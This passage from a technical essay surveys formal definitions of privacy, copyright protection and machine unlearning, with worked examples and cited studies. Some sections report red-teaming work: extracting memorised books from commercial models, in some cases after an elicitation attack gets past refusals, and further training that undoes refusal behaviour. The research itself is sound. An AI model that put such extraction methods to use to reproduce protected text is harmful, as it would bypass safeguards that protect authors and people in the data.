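Bassily and colleagues give the example of a study of pupils from several schools. The protected information is one pupil's record, but the simulator gets none of the records from that pupil's school. Suppose the study publishes the share of pupils at each school who use drugs. In a school of 500, one pupil changes the share by at most 0.2 percentage points, so adding a little noise to it satisfies differential privacy. The coupled-worlds version would forbid publishing an accurate figure for the school unless the simulator could work it out from the other schools' records.

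A developer could use the same approach to remove every document that mentions Anna, which would deal with facts that appear in more than one document. This would be a new application of the definition, and the developer would first have to find all of those documents.

The version that Bassily and colleagues study most closely is weaker than differential privacy. It removes only one record, but assumes that the observer is uncertain about the others. A social network could therefore publish its users' average income without adding noise, because the unknown incomes of millions of other users hide each person's.

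The weaker version can fail when an observer combines several releases. Suppose a company publishes the exact total income of its users, and then the exact total without Anna. Subtracting the second total from the first gives her income. Bassily and colleagues prove that two releases are safe together if each remains private when the observer also knows the other, or a simulated version of it. Differential privacy doesn't require this condition, because the limits for separate releases add up.

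### Inference from public text

None of these definitions protects information that people have already made public. In *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) identified people in an anonymized version of the Twitter network by matching its pattern of connections with that of the photo-sharing site Flickr. They re-identified a third of the users who verifiably had accounts on both sites, with an error rate of 12 per cent. Gehrke and colleagues cite a study that accurately predicted people's sexual orientation from their Facebook friends.

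Someone can use a language model to draw similar inferences from writing. Suppose Anna posts under a false name about her commute, the weather and a local festival. Somebody then pastes her posts into a prompt and asks where she lives. To answer, the model needs general knowledge of towns and festivals, which it can learn without any record of Anna. A reference model trained without her posts could give the same answer, so even a very small $\varepsilon$ would not prevent this inference.

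## A copyrighted work in the training data

An author whose novel is in the training data has a narrower claim than Anna. Copyright covers the author's expression (the particular words or images) but not the ideas behind it, so a model's answers may draw on what the novel is about as long as they don't reproduce the text. Whether a developer may copy the book to train on it is a separate legal question.

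In the United States and many other countries, an author who sues over copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to its original parts. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not copied each other. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this rule into near access-freeness, the most developed simulator-based definition for models that generate text or images.

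### Near access-freeness

For each copyrighted work $C$, the definition needs a reference model, $\mathrm{safe}_C$, that had no access to $C$ in training. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the real model answers prompt $x$ with output $y$. The model is $k$-near access-free if, for every work $C$ in the training data, every prompt and every output,

$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^{k}\,\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x).$$

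Here $k$ is a number of bits, not the permitted knowledge. If $k=0$, the two models behave identically. If $k=10$, the real model is at most 1,024 times as likely as the reference model to produce any given output.

A limit on copying follows by addition. Let $V_C$ be the set of all outputs substantially similar to $C$. Adding up the inequality over that set gives

$$p(V_C\mid x)=\sum_{y\in V_C}p(y\mid x)\le 2^{k}\sum_{y\in V_C}\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x)=2^{k}\,\mathrm{safe}_C(V_C\mid x).$$

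The model is therefore at most $2^k$ times as likely to copy the work as a model that never saw it. Such a model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a page of a novel by chance, so even a fairly large $k$ may be safe.

The argument works for any set $V_C$, so nobody has to define similarity mathematically. *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* gives the example of Andy Warhol's versions of a photograph of the musician Prince. Some differ from the photograph in many pixels, although a few bits of information can describe the change. A filter that counted matching pixels could miss these versions, but the inequality covers them if a court would put them in $V_C$.

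If a user pastes a work, such as a poem, into the prompt and asks the model to print it, the reference model would print it too, so the definition permits the copying. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting a text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software for the copy.

Near access-freeness limits only a model's outputs, whereas differential privacy limits what the weights reveal. A model could store its whole training set in its weights and still satisfy near access-freeness. Vyas and colleagues accept this because they wanted to prevent infringing outputs, not to keep the training data confidential. They also point out that a few leaked bits could expose a diagnosis but would rarely amount to copying a book.

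### Two models trained on separate halves

Training a separate reference model for every work would be hopelessly expensive. Vyas and colleagues need only two models.

1. The developer removes duplicates, so that each work appears in only one item, and splits the data into two halves, called shards.
2. The developer trains one model on each shard, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Every work is missing from at least one shard, and the model trained on that shard serves as its reference model.
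3. For each possible output, the combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities. It then scales these up so that they add to 1.

In symbols,

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}.$$

The minimum is never larger than either $q_1$ or $q_2$, so $p$ is at most $1/Z$ times either of them. The value of $k$ for this prompt, written $k_x$, is therefore at most $\log_2(1/Z)$. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, so $Z$ equals 1 minus the total variation distance,

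$$\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2)=\frac12\sum_y|q_1(y\mid x)-q_2(y\mid x)| .$$

This distance is the greatest distinguishing advantage that any test on a single output can have. The bound is

$$k_x\le-\log_2\bigl(1-\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2)\bigr).$$

Suppose each model has memorised one poem from its own shard and recites it half the time. The rest of the time, both models write the same varied mixture of other texts. The table gives the probabilities.

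| Output | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem in the first shard | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poem in the second shard | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All other texts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The total variation distance is 0.5, so $k_x$ is at most 1 bit. The combined model never outputs either poem, although the two models it combines do so constantly. If a reference model instead had a one-in-a-billion chance of outputting one of the poems, the combined model's chance of outputting it would be at most two in a billion.

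If a work appears in up to $m$ items, the developer needs $m+1$ shards to be sure that one of them lacks it. For a novel that thousands of websites quote, each shard would be too small to train a good model.

Calculating the minimum over every possible long text is also impractical. Vyas and colleagues therefore designed a filter, CP-$k$, that uses a third model trained on all the data. The filter accepts an output only if the third model is at most $2^k$ times as likely to produce it as each shard model is, and otherwise generates another. They tested the filter on an image model whose training data included many copies of two small pictures. It rejected 3.5 per cent of the outputs, and neither picture appeared among 2,000 outputs it accepted.

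The threshold in that test was 500 bits, which allows the chance of producing a particular picture to grow by a factor of up to $2^{500}$. Vyas and colleagues put the chance of producing one particular picture by accident at about $2^{-7680}$, so even after that increase it is negligible. That estimate covers only exact copies, and an accidental near-copy is much more likely.

For text, they applied the minimum rule to one token at a time, using models with 350 million parameters. On average, $k_x$ was about 7 per cent of the uncertainty in the next token. If every token were typical, a passage that the reference model would write once in $10^{100}$ attempts could appear at most about once in $10^{93}$ attempts.

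The average is a poor guide to memorised passages, however, because the shard models disagree on them. Suppose $q_1$ has memorised a sentence and gives its next word a probability of 1, while $q_2$ gives that word 0.001. The distance is 0.999 and the bound on $k_x$ rises to about 10 bits. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.001 for the memorised word and zero for every other word, so after scaling, the combined model always prints the memorised word.

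### Copying from a description

Cohen proves that this can happen with an entire work, building on an observation by Thomas Steinke. A training procedure could produce an ordinary language model and attach a table that lists each training work under a description of its ideas. The model would return a work if the prompt matched its description, and otherwise answer normally.

A developer applies the two-shard construction to this procedure, and a user enters a description of a book in the first shard. The first model returns the book with certainty. The second has never seen it but gives every text some tiny probability, say one in a billion for this book. The smaller probability is one in a billion for the book and zero for everything else, so the combined model returns the book every time. In Cohen's example, a request for rhyming advice about life's setbacks could return the whole of Dr.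 Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

This doesn't contradict the bound on $k_x$, which is about 30 bits for this prompt. A one-in-a-billion chance multiplied by $2^{30}$ is about 1, so the guarantee holds even if copying is certain. The user did nothing wrong either, since the prompt contained only ideas.

The CP-$k$ filter has a fixed threshold and would reject the book. But the model it filters would output nothing else, so, as Cohen notes, the filter might never finish running. The user would not get a copy, but could infer from the lack of output that the training data contains a work matching the description.

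### Rebuilding the data from many answers

A developer might instead require one small $k$ for all prompts. Cohen shows that a user can still recover the whole training set by sending enough prompts.

The training data can be written as a string of zeros and ones. When the prompt is the number $j$, the model prints a single digit, which matches the $j$th digit of the data with probability $2^{k}/2$. The reference model prints 0 or 1 with equal probability. No output is more than $2^k$ times as likely from the real model as from the reference model, so the real model is $k$-near access-free for any $k$ up to 1.

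At $k=1$, every digit is correct. A novel of 500,000 characters, stored at eight bits each, takes four million prompts to recover. Yet the same $k$ at most doubled a one-in-a-billion chance of copying in a single answer.

At $k=0.01$, each digit is correct only about 50.35 per cent of the time, so the user has to repeat every prompt and take the majority answer. Recovering the whole novel with 99 per cent confidence takes roughly 700,000 repetitions per digit, or nearly three trillion prompts. A small $k$ can make an attack impractical, but the definition sets no limit on the number of prompts. Cohen notes that the model could also hide each digit in ordinary writing instead of printing it openly, for example in a short code that the user calculates from the text.

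In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues extend this to an attacker interested in one particular work. For any fixed $k$ above zero, they construct a near access-free model that reveals both the work's contents and whether it was in the training data.

These models are artificial, but there is some evidence of similar failures in real ones. Cohen discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on an image model protected by a variant of the CP-$k$ filter. When prompted with only the original caption, the model copied the target picture in 0.40 per cent of single attempts. Choosing the best of many attempts raised the rate to 13.64 per cent. The variant differed enough from the published filter that the published filter's guarantee may not apply to it.

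Saha and colleagues tested the filter on language and image models they had trained further on small datasets. It barely reduced the success of attacks that tried to detect or reconstruct training items, even at strict settings. Differentially private training reduced it much more but lowered quality somewhat. On one set of pictures, a quality score fell from 0.812 to 0.729 at $\varepsilon=5$. Attacks also did worse at $\varepsilon=50$, but the formal guarantee there allows probabilities to change by a factor of about $5\times10^{21}$, so the result shows protection only against these particular attacks.

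### The user inside the definition

Cohen calls a training procedure tainted if one fixed way of using the model lets an ignorant user copy, whatever the dataset. Given only the ideas of any work in the data, this method must produce something substantially similar to a training work more than 99 per cent of the time. The method is fixed before anyone chooses the data, so the user cannot be supplying the text. Both of Cohen's constructions are tainted, so near access-freeness does not rule out tainted training.

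His alternative takes its name from clean-room design, a practice in the computer industry. Engineers who want to make a compatible product work from a description of what the original does and never see the original, so any resemblance is not the result of copying.

Clean-room protection compares a real situation with a hypothetical one. In the real situation, a user with some side information asks a model as many questions as they like and produces a finished work. In the hypothetical one, called the clean room, the same user does the same with a reference model trained without a copyrighted work $c$ or anything derived from it. The simulator is therefore a person using the reference model, and the definition compares the finished works. Unlike near access-freeness, it covers repeated prompts and prompts based on ideas.

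A user is $\beta$-blameless if, whichever work is missing from the clean room, the user has at most a probability $\beta$ of producing something similar to it there. The same limit applies to copyrighted works that were never in the data, and it must hold whatever side information the user has, which may include a copy of the book. A user who pastes in a chapter and asks for it back is not blameless, because they would produce a copy in the clean room too. Training is $(\kappa,\beta)$-clean if every $\beta$-blameless user has at most a probability $\kappa$ of copying any copyrighted work in the real situation. Cohen proves, under mild assumptions, that tainted training cannot meet this definition.

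### What differential privacy guarantees

Differentially private training meets the definition if the dataset is what Cohen calls golden, meaning that at most one item derives from any given copyrighted work. A golden dataset may contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both.

Removing a work from a golden dataset removes at most one item. By differential privacy, the user's chance of copying that work is then at most $e^\varepsilon\beta+\delta$. Adding this up over all $N$ works, plus $\beta$ for works that were never in the data, gives

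$$\kappa=(e^{\varepsilon}N+1)\beta+N\delta .$$

Cohen illustrates the formula with someone who uses a model to write a wedding toast and accepts a one-in-ten risk of copying. With $\varepsilon=5$, $N=200{,}000$ and $\delta=0$, the user needs

$$\beta\le\frac{0.1}{e^5\times200{,}000+1}\approx3.4\times10^{-9}.$$

The paper's figure for $\beta$, about one in a million, is roughly 300 times too lenient. At $\beta=10^{-6}$ the formula gives an upper bound of about 30 on the risk, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1. For a famous novelist who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk, the correct figure is about $3.4\times10^{-17}$ instead of the paper's $10^{-15}$.

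The correction matters because Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a $\beta$ between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$. The wedding toast is then feasible only if $\beta$ is near $10^{-9}$. With $\beta=10^{-6}$, the one-in-ten guarantee would hold only if the data drew on at most about 670 copyrighted works.

The formula is probably too pessimistic, since it counts every work as a separate risk. A wedding toast, for example, is unlikely to resemble most of 200,000 books and pictures. Cohen suggests counting only the works that share the user's ideas, which could greatly improve the figures.

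Preparing the data is a harder problem. Cohen thinks that building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that building one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is hopeless. Existing differentially private models don't come close to meeting the conditions. VaultGemma's guarantee, for example, protects one sequence at a time, and a typical novel fills about a hundred sequences.

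Nobody can check whether a user is blameless either, including the user. Cohen admits he has no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, except that writers seem to manage it every day. He therefore proposes a simpler compensation rule, under which the developer pays if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts could determine this by examining the data.

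### Objections from copyright law

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen quotes, object that near access-freeness gets the law wrong. Someone who copies a poem from its author's website cannot use as a defense that they would otherwise have copied it from an anthology. Yet if the training data contains both, a reference model trained without the website might still recite the poem, and the real model could then recite it without violating the definition.

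Cohen agrees that the defence would fail, because the real model had access to the poem, whatever another model might have done. He thinks the definition is useful only because it can make substantially similar outputs rare, which it does only if the reference model rarely produces them.

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran argue that definitions of this kind, including those based on differential privacy, are both too strict and too lenient. The definitions restrict uses that the law allows, such as reproducing works whose copyright has expired or quoting under the fair-use exception. They also permit copying when the same protected passage appears in many training items, because removing one item leaves the others.

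Cohen replies that he wants conditions sufficient to prevent copying, not a formula to replace copyright law. Being too strict is a drawback, but the conditions would fail at their purpose only if they were too lenient. This answers the complaint about strictness. He answers the complaint about leniency with the golden dataset, which he considers unattainable for the models most people use.

Under another legal theory, even perfect limits on outputs would not be enough to prevent infringement. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that a model that has memorised a book may itself be an infringing copy, whether or not anyone extracts the text.

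Courts have disagreed about this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, report that a German court accepted the theory in a ruling against OpenAI that was then under appeal. An English court rejected a claim against the image company Stability AI in November 2025 because it found that the model did not store its training images. In two American cases that year, against Anthropic and Meta, judges held that training on books can be fair use. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce their works.

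### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Cooper and colleagues measured memorisation in 14 open-weight models, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They split each book into overlapping 100-token passages, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. The table shows the percentage of a book covered by continuations with at least the stated probability.

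| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89 | 75.44 | 43.26 |
| Llama 1 65B, the same book | 25.48 | 15.00 | 4.40 |
| Pythia 12B, the same book | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Most models had memorised very little of most books, including *Sandman Slim*, whose author was one of those suing Meta. But Llama 3.1 70B could generate almost all of *Harry Potter* from its first few words. Such cases are easy to miss in an average, as the same model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3.

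To check that these were not lucky guesses, the researchers tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In one such novel, every continuation had a probability below $10^{-15}$, except in the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it reproduced from one Books3 title were widely copied ones, such as verses from the King James Bible.

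These checks give a rough idea of the $k$ that a real model would need. If a version of Llama trained without *Harry Potter* treated it like the new novel, then for passages covering 43 per cent of the book,

$$k\ge\log_2\frac{0.5}{10^{-15}}\approx49\text{ bits}.$$

This is only an estimate, since nobody has trained that version.

Commercial models have safeguards that open-weight models lack. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 11 copyrighted books from four commercial models, counting only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after an elicitation attack, while the other two produced it without one. Most other attempts recovered 10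 per cent of a book or less. The researchers warn against ranking the models by these results, because they used different settings for each.

GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, so it is weak evidence of how much of the book is in the weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when further training removes this kind of refusal. They trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books left out of that training. These summaries are a practical counterpart to Cohen's table of descriptions, although they are more detailed than a list of ideas because each covers only a few hundred words.

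The models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books, including single runs of more than 460 words. These percentages are easy to misread, because the researchers took 100 samples for every passage and counted any run of five or more matching words. By this measure, models trained on one author and tested on another reproduced 48.5 per cent of a book on average. But 77 per cent of the matching text was in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent was in runs of 50 or more. These long runs therefore covered about 3 per cent of a typical book. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4o's version of *Coraline*, where they covered 68.9 per cent.

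Liu and colleagues conclude that extra training on real books brings back text a model memorised earlier, rather than supplying it. Training only on novels by Haruki Murakami enabled models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, but machine-written stories had little effect.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B both before and after training it to be an assistant, so the two versions can be compared directly. By the same generous measure, the early version reproduced up to 92 per cent of a book, and the assistant reproduced between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent. After further training on Murakami, the assistant reproduced between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent, which shows that the assistant training had hidden much of the text without removing it.

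### Secrets and hazardous knowledge

A limit on ratios suits passwords better than a limit on differences, because it scales with the chance of a lucky guess. With $k=1$, one answer can at most double that chance. But $k$ has to be far smaller for a four-digit code than for a novel, because 13.3 bits are enough to reveal the whole code, while copying a page by accident is so unlikely that dozens of bits may do no harm. Small leaks also add up over several answers, and answers about a weapon that are harmless individually can be dangerous together.

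Near access-freeness has another weakness for secrets, because it only stops a model from saying something too often. The model that avoids its secret digit gives each of the other nine a probability of 1/9 instead of the simulator's 1/10, so $k$ is only $\log_2(10/9)\approx0.15$. The missing digit doesn't increase $k$, although its absence reveals the secret. A one-sided limit is enough for copyright, since an author has no reason to object if a model avoids quoting a novel. A definition for secrets has to limit the ratio between the model's and the simulator's probabilities in both directions, as differential privacy does for the probabilities it compares.

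The definition suits hazardous knowledge less well than copyright, because the harm comes from the ideas rather than their expression. A paraphrase of a method for making a virus more dangerous is as harmful as the original. Removing one paper from the reference model's training data is also not enough if ten others describe the same method, so the developer would have to remove the whole subject.

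The two-shard construction could then put every paper on the subject in one shard, but only the model trained on that shard could answer a question about the method. The same kind of disagreement between the two models made the combined model reproduce a book from its description.

Clean-room protection does not cover users who set out to copy, and the users who matter most here are people seeking a weapon. They can also train a downloadable model further, as Liu and colleagues did with Llama. A developer who wants to know what the weights contain therefore has to test the model after such training as well as in its released form.

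## A request to be deleted from a trained model

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and a similar Californian law let people require a company to erase their personal data. A company can delete Anna's medical notes from its database, but if it has also trained a model on them, the weights may still hold some of what the notes contained, and there are no separate weights for Anna's data that it could delete. Retraining from scratch without her notes usually costs too much, so unlearning methods adjust the existing weights instead. The result should match the model that retraining would have produced, which serves as the simulator.

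### Matching a retrained model

Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the data, $F$ the records to forget and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-close to retraining if, for every $D$, every $F$ and every set $W$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(D,F,A(D))\in W]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus F)\in W]+\delta ,$$

and the same holds with the two models exchanged. Perfect retraining meets this condition with $\varepsilon=\delta=0$. Differential privacy uses the same inequality but applies it to the model as first trained. Here the original model may reveal a great deal about Anna, because the condition applies only after she asks to leave.

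The probabilities cover all the random choices made in training, so nobody can confirm the condition by inspecting one set of weights. The company must also be honest, because a dishonest one could always keep a secret copy of the data, as Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) point out in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*.

Even perfect retraining can reveal a deleted record if people request deletion because of what an earlier model disclosed. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) gives an example in which a company publishes the sum of its records. The records are either −2, −1 and 2, with sum −1, or −2, 1 and 2, with sum 1. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number requests deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The new sum is 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. Someone who sees only the new sum can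 tell whether the deleted records included −1 or 1, even though the company erased them and recalculated the sum without them.

Something similar could happen if a model exposed one member of a minority group and the other members then asked for their records to be deleted. Chourasia and Shah conclude that protecting deleted records requires also protecting the records that remain, for example with differential privacy.

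### Deleting a post from a bulletin board

Companies use personal data for more than training models, so cryptographers have tried to define deletion for any service. Suppose Anna posts a message on a public bulletin board, Ben reads it, and Anna then asks the company that runs the board to delete the message.

Garg and colleagues require deletion to leave no trace. They compare what happened with a hypothetical world in which Anna never used the service. No test that examines the company's memory together with everything other people saw may be able to tell the two worlds apart. This rules out some subtle leaks, such as a gap on a disk that shows the size of a deleted file. It also rules out the bulletin board, because Ben saw Anna's message only in the real world. Garg and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that a company that shares data can no longer make sure every copy disappears.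 They also offer a weaker version for companies that pass deletion requests on to whoever received the data.

The strict definition suits private file storage, where only Anna can download her files, but it forbids any service through which users learn about one another. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) shows that revealing a single bit is enough to violate the definition. Its example is a service that tells each new user whether the current number of users is odd or even. If Anna is using the service when Ben joins, he gets a different answer than he would have without her.

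Godin and Lamontagne therefore separate deletion from secrecy. Their simulator receives everything that other people saw and must reproduce the company's memory after the deletion. If it can, the company has kept nothing about Anna that others did not already have. The bulletin board can meet this condition, but so can some companies that delete very little. For example, a company that sends its entire memory to every user passes, because the simulator can copy the memory from what the users received. Godin and Lamontagne acknowledge this and say their definition is meant for honest companies.

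An ordinary feature can cause the same problem. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2023) considers a message board that records who has read each post. The company could keep every post that somebody has read, because the simulator is given what other people saw, and that includes the post's text.

The paper's own definition, deletion-as-control, gives the simulator less information. In its hypothetical world, everyone else sends the company the same messages they really sent, but Anna sends nothing. The company's memory after the deletion must be a plausible result of those messages alone. Ben's request to read the board does not contain Anna's text, so the company must delete her post even though he read it. If Ben copied her words into a post of his own, that post may stay.

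| Definition | What the comparison must reproduce | What it starts from | Effect on the bulletin board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion-as-confidentiality (Garg and colleagues) | The company's memory and everything others saw | A world in which Anna never took part | Forbidden |
| Simulatable deletion (Godin and Lamontagne) | The company's memory | Everything others saw | Allowed, but the company may be able to keep posts that others have read |
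| Deletion-as-control (Cohen, Smith and colleagues) | The company's memory | The messages others sent | Allowed if the company deletes Anna's own posts |

To make "plausible" precise, let $R$ be the company's random choices. The simulator receives the other users' messages, $R$ and the company's final memory, and proposes alternative choices $R'$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, running the company's program on the other users' messages with $R'$ must produce the same memory. The distribution of $R'$ must also be $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-close to that of $R$, so that the simulator cannot rely on choices that would rarely occur by chance.

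A company can sometimes meet this definition while ignoring deletion requests. In one example from Cohen, Smith and colleagues, a program starts with a random string of bits $R$ and combines it with each message using XOR, written $\oplus$. If Anna's messages combine to $a$ and everyone else's to $b$, the memory ends up as $R\oplus a\oplus b$. The simulator outputs $R'=R\oplus a$ as an alternative starting string. $R'$ is as random as $R$, and starting from it gives the same memory without Anna's messages, so the company meets the definition without deleting anything.

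Similarly, a company could train a model once with differential privacy, erase the training data and never update the model. Cohen, Smith and colleagues consider this reasonable, because each record has so little effect on the model that there is hardly anything to remove. If everyone in the data asked to be deleted, the model would still work as well as before, whereas the retraining standard would require a model that had learned nothing from them.

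### How one person's departure exposes another

When a company publishes a model both before and after a deletion, an observer can compare the two, just as subtracting one total income from another revealed Anna's income. Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) recovered whole deleted sentences this way in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, using simple language models that predict each word from the one or two before it. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* presents an attack that extracts deleted data from large language models even after they have been retrained from scratch without it, when the word probabilities of both versions are available. Such comparisons are a particular problem for downloadable models, because a developer cannot recall the old version.

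A person who asks to be deleted can at least weigh this risk first. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that perfect retraining can also expose people who never asked to be deleted. One of its examples is the median, defined as the lower of the two middle values when the number of records is even.

| Records | Published median |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, **7**, 9, 12 | 7 |
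| 2, **4**, 7, 12 (after the owner of 9 leaves) | 4 |

The new median is the exact record of someone still in the data. The owner of 9 could not have learned that record from the first figure, and the owner of 4 had no say in the matter.

An exact median always reveals somebody's record, so the leak may come from the choice of statistic rather than the deletion. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues therefore give a task that a company can carry out privately once but not after repeated deletions. Suppose a clinic's patients come from a town of $n$ people, and its patient list also contains some blank entries. Each of $n$ fixed questions asks how many patients belong to a particular group of townspeople. The clinic answers only one batch of $t$ questions at a time, chosen according to the approximate number of blank entries.

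For a single release, the clinic can protect each patient with differential privacy by adding noise to its answers. The noise grows with $\sqrt t$, so it is small compared with $\sqrt n$ if each batch is a small enough part of the whole set. But an attacker who owns the blank entries can withdraw them a few at a time, and the clinic must answer the next batch after each withdrawal. Once the attacker has answers to all $n$ questions with errors much smaller than $\sqrt n$, a known method reconstructs almost the entire patient list.

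The theorem covers every procedure that stays accurate for this task after each deletion, including perfect retraining. The number of entries the attacker must own grows with $n$, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. This strongest version of the theorem uses a $\delta$ that shrinks only slowly as the dataset grows, which is weaker protection than differential privacy normally provides. For a fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the number of entries must be large compared with $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=10^{-9}$, that quantity is about 2,000, so an attacker might need many thousands of entries, which is still a small share of a dataset with hundreds of millions of records.

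The clinic's task is artificial, but the researchers also attacked a common method of sorting data into two clusters, which publishes the average of each cluster. Deleting a point changes the averages and can move another person's point to the other cluster. If a cluster of ten points with an average of 3 becomes a cluster of nine with an average of 2.8, the point that left was $10\times3-9\times2.8=4.8$. In simulations, an attacker who owned some of the points identified several of the other points this way. None of these attacks involved a language model.

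### A simulator for those who stay

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects the remaining records. Let $A(D)$ be the first release, and let $A(D,y_1,\dots,y_i)$ be the release after the deletion of records $y_1$ to $y_i$. The procedure is $k$-undeleted-safe if there is a simulator $S$ such that, for every dataset and every sequence of up to $k$ deletions,

$$S\bigl(A(D),y_1,\dots,y_k\bigr)\approx\bigl(A(D),\,A(D,y_1),\,\dots,\,A(D,y_1,\dots,y_k)\bigr).$$

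The simulator receives the first release and the deleted records and must produce every later release. The attacker may therefore know whatever the first release revealed about anyone, and the full records of the people whose data was deleted. Stricter versions cover attackers who have side information and choose each deletion after seeing the results of earlier deletions.

The exact sum meets the definition, since the simulator can subtract the deleted record from the first sum. So does the bulletin board, because the original page and the deleted post determine the new page. The exact median does not meet it, because the first median and the deleted record don't always determine the new median. With the records 2, 4, 7, 9 and 12, the simulator receives the median, 7, and the deleted record, 9, and has to produce 4, the lower of the two middle values that remain. If the second record were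 3, it would receive the same two numbers and have to produce 3. Any simulator must therefore be wrong at least half the time for one of these datasets.

Many kinds of statistical learning can also meet the definition. The company adds noise once to the totals that its model depends on, then subtracts the exact contribution of each person who leaves. The later totals can be calculated from the first noisy totals and the deleted records, so they reveal nothing new about the people who remain. For a median, the company could start from a noisy count of the records in each range of values. For tasks that need more than this, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues allow declared leakage, which is a stated function of the data that the simulator also receives.

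However, the definition does not require the company to delete anything. A company that published 7 and ignored every request would satisfy it, as the researchers acknowledge. The definition would have to be combined with one of the definitions of deletion above. It also does not protect people who leave, because the simulator receives their records.

### TOFU's statistical test

To test an unlearning method, researchers need a case in which training the reference model is practical. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created one in *TOFU* by having GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They trained an existing language model on all 4,000 pairs. They made reference models by training the original model on all the pairs except those about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. An unlearning method must make the fully trained model forget those authors. The benchmark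 was still among the most widely used in September 2026, according to *UnlearningSoup* (2026).

The test starts with a score called the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with the right one. One question is about the genre in which an author named Carmen Montenegro writes. The right answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. Let $\tilde a$ be a reworded version of the right answer to question $q$, let $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_5$ be five wrong answers, and let $|a|$ be the number of tokens in an answer. Then

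$$R(q)=\frac{\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}P(\hat a_j\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_j|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}} .$$

The exponents keep long answers from scoring low merely because of their length. The ratio is usually well below 1 if the model has learned about the author, and should be closer to 1 if it is guessing.

The researchers calculate this ratio for every question about the forgotten authors, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference model. For each value $r$, let $F_u(r)$ and $F_r(r)$ be the shares of the two models' ratios that are no larger than $r$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between these shares,

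$$G=\max_r|F_u(r)-F_r(r)| .$$

This gap is the distinguishing advantage of the best test that compares the truth ratio for one random question with a cut-off. The statistical test turns the gap into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value the forget quality and treat the two models as distinguishable when it is below 0.05.

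A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the models are the same, especially when there are few questions. With 2 forgotten authors and 40 questions, the gap must reach about 0.30 for the p-value to fall below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. An unlearned model can therefore pass the smaller test even if an observer could distinguish it from the reference model with an advantage of nearly 0.3.

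Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, including gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the correct answers less likely. When the Llama 2 model had to forget two authors, the p-value never exceeded 0.01. With more authors to forget, some methods scored well, but the models became unusable. One answered a question about an author's plans by repeating the word "running". Newer methods do better, and the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that one of them passes the test with little loss of other abilities.

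### Whether the scores mean anything

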